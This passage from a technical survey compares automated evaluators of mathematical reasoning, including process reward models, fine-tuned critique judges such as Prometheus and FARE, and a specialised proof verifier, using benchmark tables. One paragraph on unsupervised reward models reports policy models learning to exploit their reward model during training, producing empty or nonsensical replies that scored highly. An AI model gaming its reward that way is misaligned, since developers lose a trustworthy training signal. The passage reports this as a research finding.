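| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Whole solution | | | | 0.30 (minimum) | 0.20 (maximum) |

The evaluator rejects this solution because of step 3. If it averaged the validity scores instead, the solution would score 0.72 and pass. Xia and colleagues found that taking the minimum worked better than averaging for validity, while averaging worked slightly better for redundancy.

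### The comparison with GPT-4

To compare ReasonEval with GPT-4, Xia and colleagues built MR-MATH, the set of 159 solutions with correct final answers mentioned earlier. Undergraduates with a solid background in mathematics found a wrong step in 83 of them. The scores are macro F1:

| Evaluator | Whole solution | Individual steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 59.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 73.2 | 61.0 |
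| ReasonEval from Llama 2 7B | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| ReasonEval from Mistral 7B | 78.0 | 68.6 |
| ReasonEval from Llemma 34B | 79.6 | 77.5 |

The best version started from Llemma 34B, an open-weight model with extra training on mathematical text. Its six-point lead on whole solutions is about ten solutions and could be due to chance. Its lead of more than 16 points on individual steps is much more convincing. Xia and colleagues tried seven base models. Choosing the best one on the same test inflates the result a little, but six of the seven beat GPT-4 on steps and five beat it on whole solutions. The Llama 2 version did neither, so fine-tuning doesn't make up for a base model that is weak at mathematics.

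Neither kind of evaluator was very good at finding redundant steps. On 300 other solutions, half of which contained a redundant step, the 34B version scored 58.3 and GPT-4 scored 57.1. Random guessing would score about 50.

MR-GSM8K, the school-level benchmark, was a harder test of ReasonEval because its training data contained no labelled solutions to those problems:

| Evaluator | Ordinary: solution | Ordinary: steps | Reversed: solution | Reversed: steps |
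|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 81.7 | 69.0 | 72.2 | 52.2 |
| ReasonEval from Llemma 34B | 81.0 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 69.3 |
| ReasonEval from Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 61.5 |

GPT-4 kept a slight lead on whole solutions to ordinary problems, and the 34B evaluator did better on the other three measures. The Mistral version had nearly matched the 34B version on whole solutions in MR-MATH, but it fell about 20 points behind GPT-4 on whole solutions to ordinary problems. A developer could not have foreseen this gap from the MR-MATH scores alone.

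These results support the premise for problems with short answers and for the version of GPT-4 that Xia and colleagues tested. Prompted judges that use reasoning models have since performed better.

### What cheap grading made possible

Xia and colleagues used the 34B evaluator to score 100 sampled solutions to each MATH problem from each of ten models. Even with 500 problems, that would be 500,000 solutions. Grading them with a prompted judge would cost $62,500 at the 12.5 cents per judgement in the worked budget above.

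They wanted to know how often a right answer came with a wrong step. This happened less often as models improved, but the rate levelled off at about 20%. The last column in the table multiplies the share of right answers by the share of those with no detected error:

| Model | Right answers | Right answers with a wrong step | Right answer and no wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abel 70B | 25.7% | 20.0% | 20.6% |
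| Abel 7B, later version | 30.0% | 22.8% | 23.2% |
| WizardMath 70B | 18.7% | 16.5% | 15.6% |
| WizardMath 7B, later version | 31.0% | 16.7% | 25.8% |

The later Abel 7B got more answers right than Abel 70B, but a slightly larger share of its right answers came from solutions with a wrong step. A more accurate model's right answers are therefore not necessarily more trustworthy. The more accurate model in each pair still wrote more solutions that were sound throughout, because it got more answers right.

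The exact rates depend on the cut-off, which Xia and colleagues lowered from 0.5 to 0.25 for this study, partly because of human checks of two other models. For those models, the evaluator estimated that 29.8% and 31.3% of right answers were flawed, and people found 29.2% and 28.3%. The figures agree closely, but this isn't an independent test because the same checks helped set the cut-off. The evaluator's error rates may also differ between models, which could easily account for a gap of three points.

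They also used a 7B version to select training data. From 10,000 solutions, they removed those with low validity or high redundancy, leaving 57%. A model trained on the remainder solved 22.0% of MATH problems, compared with 22.2% for one trained on all 10,000 and 20.0% for one trained on a random selection of the same size. They graded the answers with an answer key rather than the evaluator, so the gain over random selection isn't just an artifact of the evaluator's scoring.

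### Replacing the human labellers

PRM800K covers one set of problems, and repeating the labelling for another field would be expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with a program. It cuts a solution off after a given step and has a language model finish it eight times. If any of the eight attempts reaches the known answer, the step is labelled "correct". A softer version of the label records the share of attempts that succeed. The program labelled about 440,000 solutions, nearly six times as many as in PRM800K.

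These labels measure whether a model can still reach the right answer after a step, not whether the step is correct. In the polar-coordinates example, step 5 wrongly subtracts 2π from an angle that was already in range. A continuation could add 2π back and give the correct answer, so the wrong step would get the label "correct". The opposite mistake is common on hard problems. If the model reaches the right answer from a correct step only 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the step gets the label "wrong". If it recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, that step has a 57% chance of getting the label "correct".

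Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the effect of this noise. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and tested it on ProcessBench, where the evaluator has to find the first error. The scores are balanced F1:

| Source of labels | Training examples | School-level problems | Hardest group | Average of four groups |
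|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A prompted judge, same new data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Labels from continuations worked best on easy problems, where the model that finishes the solutions seldom fails, and worked badly on hard ones. In the hardest group, the evaluator trained on the new continuation labels recognised only 54% of the correct solutions, while the one trained on human labels recognised 86%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the prompted judge that labelled the data, had open weights, so a developer could repeat this method without a proprietary model.

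The ranking changed when Zhang and colleagues used the same evaluators to choose the best of eight candidate solutions. The new continuation labels did best and human labels came third of the four, though the average scores were within two points and no evaluator beat a majority vote on the answer. This test counts only final answers, so it doesn't penalise an evaluator for approving flawed reasoning that happens to end correctly. Zhang and colleagues also found that many existing PRMs often gave their lowest score to the final-answer step, which suggests that the PRMs had learned to check the answer more than the reasoning. Choosing the best solution is therefore a poor test of how well a PRM finds errors.

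To address this, they kept a solution only when the continuations and the judge agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the data remained, and an evaluator trained on it was about as good as the one trained on all the judge's labels. They used this filtering to build Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which they released in 7B and 72B versions.

Other researchers have looked for labels that take less work to produce. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) scores a step by how far it shifts a model's probability towards the known answer and away from a wrong one. This cut labelling time and computing by more than 80% compared with continuations, but it still needs an answer key. *ScalePRM* (2025) works without one by combining the verdicts of a model that checks each solution up to 16 times.

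A strong proprietary judge can also supply the training labels. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, had Gemini 3 Pro label the steps of about 33,000 solutions and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the labels. The small model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.602, almost as high as Gemini's 0.639. Both models were given the correct final answer, so the result doesn't show how well they would judge a proof. A team could keep using the small model after Google retires Gemini 3 Pro, so the team would depend on Google only while collecting the labels.

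### Unsupervised PRMs

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used neither step labels nor final answers. They placed a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that a general model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gave to that sign. Suppose the probability of a plus is 0.9 after step 1, 0.8 after step 2 and 0.3 after step 3. The possible verdicts then have these scores:

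| Verdict | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First error in step 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| First error in step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.180 |
| First error in step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.504 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.216 |

Scoring one solution at a time this way is a simple form of prompted judging. Gadetsky and colleagues improved on it by putting about 13 solutions in one prompt, so that the verdicts on earlier solutions served as examples for later ones. They then trained a PRM to choose the verdicts that scored highest together. This method favoured giving every solution the same verdict, such as "no error", so they added a penalty for doing so.

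The trained PRM beat the same model scoring solutions one at a time by 8.5 to 13.3 points in all four groups of ProcessBench. But its average balanced F1 was about 48, compared with 56.5 for the 7B evaluator that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their PRM may be worse than the best supervised PRMs at locating errors. They emphasise that it does about as well as those PRMs at choosing among eight solutions, but even evaluators that are poor at locating errors do well on that test.

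The unsupervised PRM also seemed harder to exploit as a source of reward. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained against a PRM built from human labels, training collapsed within 50 updates. In a similar run, Qwen2.5-7B began giving empty or nonsensical replies that the PRM scored highly. With the unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed its training without any such signs. Qwen2.5-7B eventually learned to exploit the unsupervised PRM too, though later in its training.

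### Why good scores don't carry over to proofs

On ProcessBench, fine-tuned PRMs looked like good replacements for a proprietary judge. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, list 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, well above GPT-4o's 61.9 and not far below GPT-5's 84.6. Pandit and colleagues then tested the same PRM on Hard2Verify, which consists mostly of proofs by leading models. Its score for finding the first error fell to 37.3. They tested six PRMs in all, and the table gives balanced F1 for four of them and two prompted judges:

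| Evaluator | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 42.4 | 57.6 | 32.5 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 34.1 | 29.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |

The 72B PRM still did better on all three tasks than GPT-4.1, an older kind of prompted judge that doesn't reason at length, but it was far behind GPT-5. Its balanced accuracy on whole solutions was 66.8%, which gives a Youden's J of 0.34. About a third of a true difference between two models would therefore appear in their pass rates, compared with about four-fifths for GPT-5. A developer using the PRM would need roughly five and a half times as many solutions to detect the same improvement. The PRM is cheap enough that grading them might still cost less, but the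 developer would also have to find that many more hard problems.

Several differences between short-answer problems and proofs probably contribute to the drop. One, noted by Pandit and colleagues, is that many PRMs learn whether a step could lead to a correct, usually short, final answer, and a proof has no such answer. A step that asserts a true claim without proving it can still lead to a correct answer, so it may be harmless on a short-answer problem. In a proof, the missing argument may be most of what the solution needed to show.

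The marking rules also differ. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, while Hard2Verify's stricter rules reject any unsupported claim and any step that depends on an earlier mistake. In the training set-up they describe, Zhang and colleagues removed all steps after the first error, so a PRM trained that way has no training examples of how to mark them. This may explain why their 72B model did much worse on individual steps than on whole solutions, but it can't explain the low score for finding the first error.

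The lack of written reasoning probably also makes PRMs of this kind less accurate. They have to score each step as soon as they reach its end, so they can't first try a counterexample, check that a case analysis is complete or return to an earlier definition. Extra reasoning made prompted judges more accurate on Hard2Verify.

### PRMs trained on proofs

Newer PRMs score higher on ProcessBench, but there is less evidence about how well they judge proofs. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a June 2026 survey, collects scores for many PRMs. One of them, ActPRM-X, built on the Qwen 7B model and raised its ProcessBench average from 73.5 to 76.0. The survey has no Hard2Verify score for ActPRM-X or the unsupervised PRM.

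The best evidence that training on proofs helps comes from *LeanPRM*, the October 2026 work whose labels Claude Opus 5 audited. A proprietary model wrote each step of a proof both in ordinary language and in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, without seeing whether the Lean version worked. The researchers then ran the Lean version and labelled the steps before the first failure correct and all steps from that failure on wrong. In one proof, step 5 asserted without justification that an operation leaves x unchanged, so steps 5 and 6 were both labelled wrong. A second model call filtered out failures that came only from Lean's syntax. The final set has 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps.

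The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to read the ordinary-language proof, write out its reasoning and then label each step. For a flawed proof, the largest part of the reward was the share of correct steps it accepted multiplied by the share of wrong steps it rejected, so accepting every step would score zero on that part.

They also trained the same model on PRM800K, with the same method and the same number of updates. Both versions write out their reasoning, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training data. The ProcessBench scores are balanced F1, and the others are balanced accuracy on whole solutions:

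| Evaluator | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench (Olympiad proofs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on *LeanPRM* | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

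On ProcessBench, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on human labels did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and came within two points of Claude Fable 5.1. The premise therefore still holds for short-answer problems against 2026's proprietary models. The strongest judges may be close to the limit set by disagreements among the human markers, which would make the remaining gaps hard to interpret.

Compared with training on PRM800K, training on proofs raised the score on Hard2Verify by almost ten points and lowered it on ProcessBench by about eight. Part of that drop probably comes from different marking rules, because an evaluator trained to reject unjustified steps will reject some that are labelled correct in ProcessBench. A developer therefore needs to match the evaluator's training data to both the kind of problem and the standard of rigour.

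The *LeanPRM* evaluator was still 8 to 13 points behind the prompted proprietary models on Hard2Verify and further behind on the Olympiad proofs. When choosing among 16 proofs of the same Olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice. The version trained on PRM800K picked a correct one only 33.2% of the time, because it accepted about 79% of the proofs, whereas people marked only 30% correct.

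Doubling the evaluator's size from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters hardly helped. A 4-billion-parameter version trained for longer scored 79.0 on Hard2Verify, close to Claude Opus 5's 81.0, but its training data was also different, so it isn't clear what caused the gain.

Better labels might also help. In the first audit, Claude Opus 5 found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs labelled wrong. Most of these disputes involved failures in the Lean version rather than in the mathematics, so the researchers removed the categories responsible. But in the two largest categories they kept, Claude Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 supposedly wrong steps to be sound. An evaluator trained on such labels will learn some false objections. The researchers also didn't train on the same proofs with labels from a prompted judge, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the Lean labels and how much from training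 on proofs.

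## Fine-tuned evaluators that write a critique

Unlike a PRM, an evaluator that writes a critique first can redo a calculation or look for a missing case before giving a verdict, and a developer can read the critique. If such an evaluator judged as well as a proprietary model, it would satisfy the objection's fifth premise and avoid the main weaknesses of PRMs. Since 2023, several teams have reported results close to or above those of the best proprietary judges, though these results have held up best on material similar to the evaluator's training data.

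### Prometheus and its claim to equal GPT-4

Kim and colleagues built Prometheus by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to grade long answers from 1 to 5. They wanted to stop relying on GPT-4 because OpenAI did not disclose how it worked, could change it at will and charged too much. They estimated that using GPT-4 to compare four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000, or about 12.5 cents per judgement if that means 16 models. They also worried about neutrality if a company controls the tool academics use for evaluation.

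GPT-4 produced nearly all of the training data for Prometheus. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics, each defining a criterion and describing what earns each mark from 1 to 5. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 rubrics and wrote 20 requests for each. For every request, it wrote five answers, one for each mark, with feedback explaining the mark, and another top-scoring answer as a reference. Prometheus learned from these 100,000 graded answers to write the feedback first and then the mark.

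GPT-4 wrote the answers in this collection, and each is labelled with the mark it was written to deserve. Nobody checked whether the answers deserved those marks. This affects one of the paper's comparisons, which used new answers made in the same way. Prometheus's marks had a correlation of 0.860 with the intended marks, compared with 0.743 for GPT-4's own grading. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on similar data gave their model an advantage on this test.

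Prometheus also needs a good deal of help from its user. The researchers retrained the 7-billion-parameter version without each part of the training material in turn, and measured the correlation with GPT-4's marks:

| Training material | New answers made the same way, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench (80 chatbot questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No written feedback | 0.673 | 0.413 |
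| No reference answer | 0.626 | 0.349 |

The reference answer mattered most, so a developer using Prometheus would do best to supply one for every problem. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers in two of the paper's tests.

The claim that Prometheus equals GPT-4 depended mainly on 45 answers, each with its own rubric. Prometheus's marks correlated with those of human graders at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for Prometheus runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so either model could be the better one. The researchers also left out all questions on coding and mathematics, where they say GPT-4 is still hard to beat.

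On larger tests, Prometheus was clearly behind GPT-4. On MT-Bench, it agreed with people's choices between chatbot replies 57.7% of the time, compared with 63.9% for GPT-4. On a set about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the figures were 79.2% and 88.7%. Prometheus had no reference answers in either test.

Crowd workers preferred Prometheus's critiques to GPT-4's in 58.6% of comparisons. They rejected GPT-4's critiques mostly for being too general and Prometheus's mostly for being too critical.

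### What happened on other formats

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested Prometheus and three similar evaluators on one another's test sets. (This is a different team from the one behind pessimistic verification.) JudgeLM and PandaLM had learned to compare two replies, Prometheus to mark one reply, and Auto-J to do both. The table gives accuracy, except for the marking test, where it gives the correlation with the intended marks:

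| Evaluator | Choosing a reply, PandaLM's test | Marking a reply, Prometheus's test | Conversations of several turns | Adversarial pairs, worst to best of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 68.2% | 0.398 | 48.7% | 23–47% |
| PandaLM | 69.0% | 0.417 | 55.2% | 17–43% |
| Auto-J | 72.2% | 0.614 | 51.7% | 21–47% |
| Prometheus | 45.3% | 0.864 | 53.2% | 17–33% |
| GPT-4 | 75.8% | 0.742 | 66.9% | 64–77% |

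Prometheus scored highest on its own test but did poorly at choosing between replies. When asked to choose directly, it was right 29.0% of the time. The 45.3% in the table comes from having it score each reply separately and comparing the scores.

The results on the adversarial pairs are the most worrying for anyone who wants to grade reasoning. In each pair, one reply follows the instruction, and the other doesn't but is more fluent or detailed. All four evaluators scored below 50%, the level expected from random guessing, on all four sets. They had evidently learned to reward good presentation, and strong models usually present even flawed proofs well.

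Fine-tuned evaluators gained little from rewritten instructions. On a test of detecting invented facts in dialogues, Auto-J scored 63.1% with a prompt about factual accuracy and 64.5% with its original general prompt. GPT-4 scored 84.5%. When the prompt told JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both still used their old output format.

Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. Huang and colleagues write that both techniques improved the proprietary models, but in their own results the examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy, from 75.8% to 64.9%. The fine-tuned evaluators' failure to follow new instructions is better evidence against them than their drop in accuracy with examples.

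This rigidity would be a practical problem for a judge of reasoning steps. A developer can ask a prompted judge to ignore loose notation such as arctan(3/0) by adding a sentence to the prompt. If a fine-tuned evaluator disregards the prompt, the developer has to retrain it.

### A classifier that writes

Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning a language model on one task turns it into a task-specific classifier, which sorts inputs by patterns in its training data and no longer follows general instructions. To test this, they trained three models on the same data: a 7-billion-parameter language model that wrote out its verdict, the same model with a new final layer that could only output a class or a score, and DeBERTa, a text classifier about one-twentieth the size.

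On JudgeLM's test, the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. On Prometheus's test, their marks all correlated with one another at above 0.95, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63. The ability to write text added almost nothing. DeBERTa even scored higher than the four published evaluators on all four adversarial sets, though it scored above chance on only one.

The experiment shows that a small classifier could pass the tests on which these evaluators' reputations were based. It is weaker evidence about what fine-tuning necessarily does to a model, since any three models trained on the same labels will tend to agree. Each of the four evaluators was also trained on only one or two grading formats, with a fixed prompt. More varied training might have kept them more flexible.

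### Sending the uncertain half to GPT-4

Huang and colleagues used the fine-tuned evaluators as the cheap first stage of a cascade called CascadedEval. The method estimates an evaluator's confidence from the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. For example, the entropy is 0.06 if the evaluator gives two verdicts probabilities of 99% and 1%, and 0.67 if it gives them 60% and 40%. The method averages the entropy over the whole reply and subtracts the same measure for the model before fine-tuning, which is meant to isolate the confidence that came from training as a judge. GPT-4 then judges the half of the items on which the evaluator was least confident.

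Over four test sets, JudgeLM alone averaged 69.7%, GPT-4 averaged 78.9% and the cascade averaged 77.5%. With Auto-J in the first stage, the cascade averaged 77.2%. Huang and colleagues describe the cascade as on a par with GPT-4 at half the API cost. That is fair for the sets where the cascade scored slightly higher than GPT-4, but a little generous for the average.

None of the four sets included adversarial pairs, on which the evaluators had done worst. The cascade would keep the evaluators' confident errors on such pairs. The cascade also leaves half of the verdicts to a proprietary model, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the GPT-4 snapshot that Huang and colleagues used.

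### FARE: five tasks and 2.5 million examples

A later family of evaluators, FARE, is a better test of whether variety solves the problem. Xu and colleagues, who describe it in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, collected 2.5 million training examples covering five tasks:

- choosing the better of two replies
- finding wrong steps
- checking an answer against a reference
- checking an answer without one
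- giving a rating

About 1.4 million of the examples came from existing collections. For many of the rest, the researchers had twelve models answer questions and used an answer key to label the replies. For tasks in which a model calls a software tool, they inserted errors, such as a missing argument, into correct calls.

Most of these examples have a correct verdict but no critique. Earlier projects usually had a stronger model write the critiques. FARE instead learned from its own, in repeated rounds:

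1. The current version of the evaluator writes four critiques and verdicts for each example in a large batch.
2. A program discards every attempt with a wrong verdict and keeps one of the others at random. If all four are wrong, it drops the example.
3. The evaluator trains on the attempts that remain, and the new version starts on the next batch.

The larger model, FARE-20B, started from the open-weight gpt-oss-20B and trained on batches of 250,000 examples. The smaller one, FARE-8B, first trained on verdicts from another open-weight model, so it depended partly on a teacher model.

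This method checks only the verdict, not the reasoning. If a model guessed at random between two replies, at least one of its four attempts would be right 94% of the time, and it would then train on whatever justification came with the correct guess. A model is much less likely to find the first wrong step by luck, so the critiques for that task are probably sounder.

The scores below are balanced F1 for ProcessBench and accuracy for the others. On JudgeBench, a judge gets credit only if it picks the right reply in both orders, so guessing would score 25%:

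| Test | gpt-oss-20B before training | FARE-20B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| ProcessBench, hardest group | 68.2 | 79.9 | 76.9 |
| JudgeBench | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |
| RM-Bench (replies with misleading style) | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
| Final answers against a reference, hard set | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 |
| Choosing the right use of a software tool | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |

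FARE-20B was almost as good as GPT-5 at finding the first error in competition solutions (ProcessBench), and better on the hardest problems. But it was more than 20 points behind on JudgeBench, which includes logic puzzles, code and specialist questions. The judge often has to solve these problems itself to know which reply is right, and training on verdicts probably can't improve a small model's ability to do that by much. FARE's examples of wrong steps all came from mathematics, which would explain why the gain from training was twice as large on ProcessBench as on JudgeBench.

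FARE addresses part of Huang and colleagues' criticism. It handles five formats, and FARE-20B is rarely misled by style. However, gpt-oss-20B was almost as hard to mislead before the training, so this resistance mostly comes from the better starting model. Training did make FARE less sensitive to the order of the replies. Across five sets of paired replies, FARE-20B gave the same verdict in both orders 82.9% of the time, up from 77.8% before training.

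The two sizes also differ in how much their accuracy depends on writing a critique. When Xu and colleagues had FARE-20B give only a verdict, without any reasoning, its ProcessBench score fell from 84.4 to 73.3. FARE-8B scored 63.5 with a critique and 63.7 without. The smaller model therefore behaves much like the classifier that Huang and colleagues described, and its explanations may have little to do with its verdicts.

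*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* reports that FARE-20B scored 41.5 at finding the first error in the hard proofs of Hard2Verify, up from 31.4 for gpt-oss-20B. FARE-20B correctly located the error in only 28.5% of the flawed solutions. On the same task, Pandit and colleagues measured 69.7 for GPT-5 and 45.3 for gpt-oss-20B without any fine-tuning. They used a different prompt and probably let gpt-oss-20B reason for longer, since both FARE papers' figures for it come from its low reasoning setting. Longer reasoning may therefore improve gpt-oss-20B's score on proofs as much as fine-tuning on 2.5 million examples.

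Because FARE's weights are public, researchers can also adjust its internal state. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* found that an evaluator's tendency to accept or reject a step is already detectable in this state at the paragraph break before it discusses that step. The researchers averaged the state separately over cases where the evaluator rejected a wrong step and cases where it accepted one. The difference between the two averages gave a direction of greater strictness, and they found a direction of greater leniency in a similar way.

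A small auxiliary model then guessed whether each solution was sound, and the system shifted FARE-20B's state towards strictness or leniency accordingly. This raised its Hard2Verify score from 41.5 to 51.1 for about 30% more computation, while a majority vote over eight ordinary runs reached only 42.7. Customers of a proprietary service can't adjust the model's state in this way.

### Keeping up with the model under development

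A fine-tuned evaluator learns from the output of particular models, but the models it has to grade keep changing. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They sorted nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. From each group's solutions, they made pairs with one right and one wrong answer. They fine-tuned three open-weight models, using three methods, to pick the right answer.

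Every evaluator trained on the weak group's solutions did worse on the strong group's. This could be because strong models' mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. But training the same evaluators on the strong group's solutions instead improved their accuracy on those solutions in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, which is better evidence that the original training had gone out of date. The gain was very small with plain imitation of good critiques and largest with a method that contrasts good critiques with bad ones.

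The updated evaluators remained nearly as accurate on the weak group's solutions as evaluators trained specifically on those solutions, and were sometimes more accurate. A developer who retrains an evaluator halfway through a project can therefore use the new one to regrade early versions.

Singh and colleagues also found that nearly all the evaluators did better on problems from their training data than on new ones, even though the solutions were new in both cases. This can help a developer who tests every version of a model on the same problems, as long as they don't expect the same accuracy on other problems.

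### A verifier for one set of proofs

Kong and colleagues took this kind of specialisation much further with the verifier they built for AdvancedMathBench. They needed a reliable way to grade models' proofs of the benchmark's 245 problems, and no prompted model was good enough. They started from Intern-S2-Preview, the open-weight model they had used to select difficult proofs.

Mathematicians supplied about 2,000 annotations of proofs, each with a verdict, an analysis and the location of any fatal error. Most of the hard proofs contained errors, so a model trained only on them would learn to reject proofs too often. To get more valid examples, Kong and colleagues gave flawed proofs back to the models that had written them, along with the mathematicians' suggested corrections. Strong models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, then checked the repaired proofs. About 1,200 passed and were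 added to the training set as correct.

The verifier was trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote 16 critiques of each proof, and gpt-oss-120B compared them with the experts' analysis. A critique received a reward of 1 if its verdict and reasons matched the experts' and it raised no significant false objections. It received 0.75 if it found the first fatal error but missed lesser ones, and 0.5 if it rejected a bad proof for largely the wrong reasons. A wrong verdict received nothing. FARE's training, by contrast, gives full credit for a correct verdict even when the reasons are wrong.

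Kong and colleagues tested each addition on 94 proofs that they had kept out of the training:

| Judge | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Trained with a reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Trained with a reward for the reasons too | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| With more expert annotations | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
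| With eight passes, all of which must accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |

Rewarding the verifier's reasons helped it catch more flawed proofs, even when the test scored only its verdict. More annotations alone made it too strict, as expected. Adding the repaired proofs corrected this and gave the largest gain of any addition, almost 13 points.

If a developer compared two versions of a model, the finished verifier's pass rates would show about 64% of the true difference, compared with 43% for GPT-5.5. The developer would need about 2.2 times as many solutions to detect the same improvement with GPT-5.5 as with the verifier.

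This is the strongest result for the fifth premise on hard proofs, but the comparison favours the verifier in several ways. The finished verifier reads each proof eight times. With a single reading, its lead in balanced F1 shrinks from 11.5 points to 8.5. The test also has only 94 proofs, and if half of them were valid, each rate would have a margin of error of roughly 11 points.

The verifier also receives a reference solution when it grades the benchmark. According to the paper's notes on its prompts, only the verifier gets one, so GPT-5.5 may have had to judge the proofs without it. The 94 proofs were new, but the training set contained many other proofs of the same problems, and Singh and colleagues' results suggest that this gives the verifier a real advantage. Nobody knows yet how well it would judge proofs of other theorems.

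This narrowness may be acceptable for iterative development. A team that tests twenty versions of a model on one fixed set of problems only needs a judge that is good at those problems, and the team can write reference solutions for them once. It is less clear whether the verifier stays accurate as the model improves and makes subtler mistakes.

### Dependence in training and dependence in use

Using an open evaluator frees a team from a proprietary service when it grades solutions, but that service may still have shaped the evaluator:

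| Evaluator | Proprietary models' part in the training data | What it needs when grading |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 wrote most rubrics and all requests, answers, marks and feedback | A rubric and, for best results, a reference answer |
| FARE | Leading models supplied some of the existing labels; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote some of the graded answers | Nothing beyond the task |
| AdvancedMathBench verifier | GPT-5.5 helped check the repaired proofs | A reference solution |

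Depending on GPT-4 to train an evaluator matters less than depending on it for every evaluation. GPT-4 was a one-off expense in training Prometheus, and a developer who downloads Prometheus can still run it today, even though OpenAI has shut down the 2023 GPT-4 snapshots.

The older model's mistakes still influence the evaluator. If GPT-4 tends to praise polished but wrong answers, an evaluator trained on its verdicts will learn to do the same, and publishing the weights won't fix that. The influence varies a lot between these projects. In FARE's synthetic mathematics data, GPT-4o may have written a solution, but the label of right or wrong came from an answer key. In the AdvancedMathBench data, experts made the original judgements, though they could see models' verdicts while they worked and were told not to trust them.

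GPT-5.5 had a small role in that project, but it checked the repaired proofs, which gave the largest gain. If 80% of those proofs were sound and GPT-5.5 checked them alone, with the error rates it had on VerifierBench, about 8% of the proofs it passed would still be wrong, and the verifier would learn to accept them. A second checker would reduce that share, unless it missed the same errors. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro had nearly the same error rates as GPT-5.5, so a team could probably check the repaired proofs without a proprietary model.

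A fine-tuned evaluator also depends on the original judge's provider whenever it needs new training data, and Singh and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators need fresh examples as the models they grade improve. By then the provider may have withdrawn the judge or changed its terms on training with a model's output.

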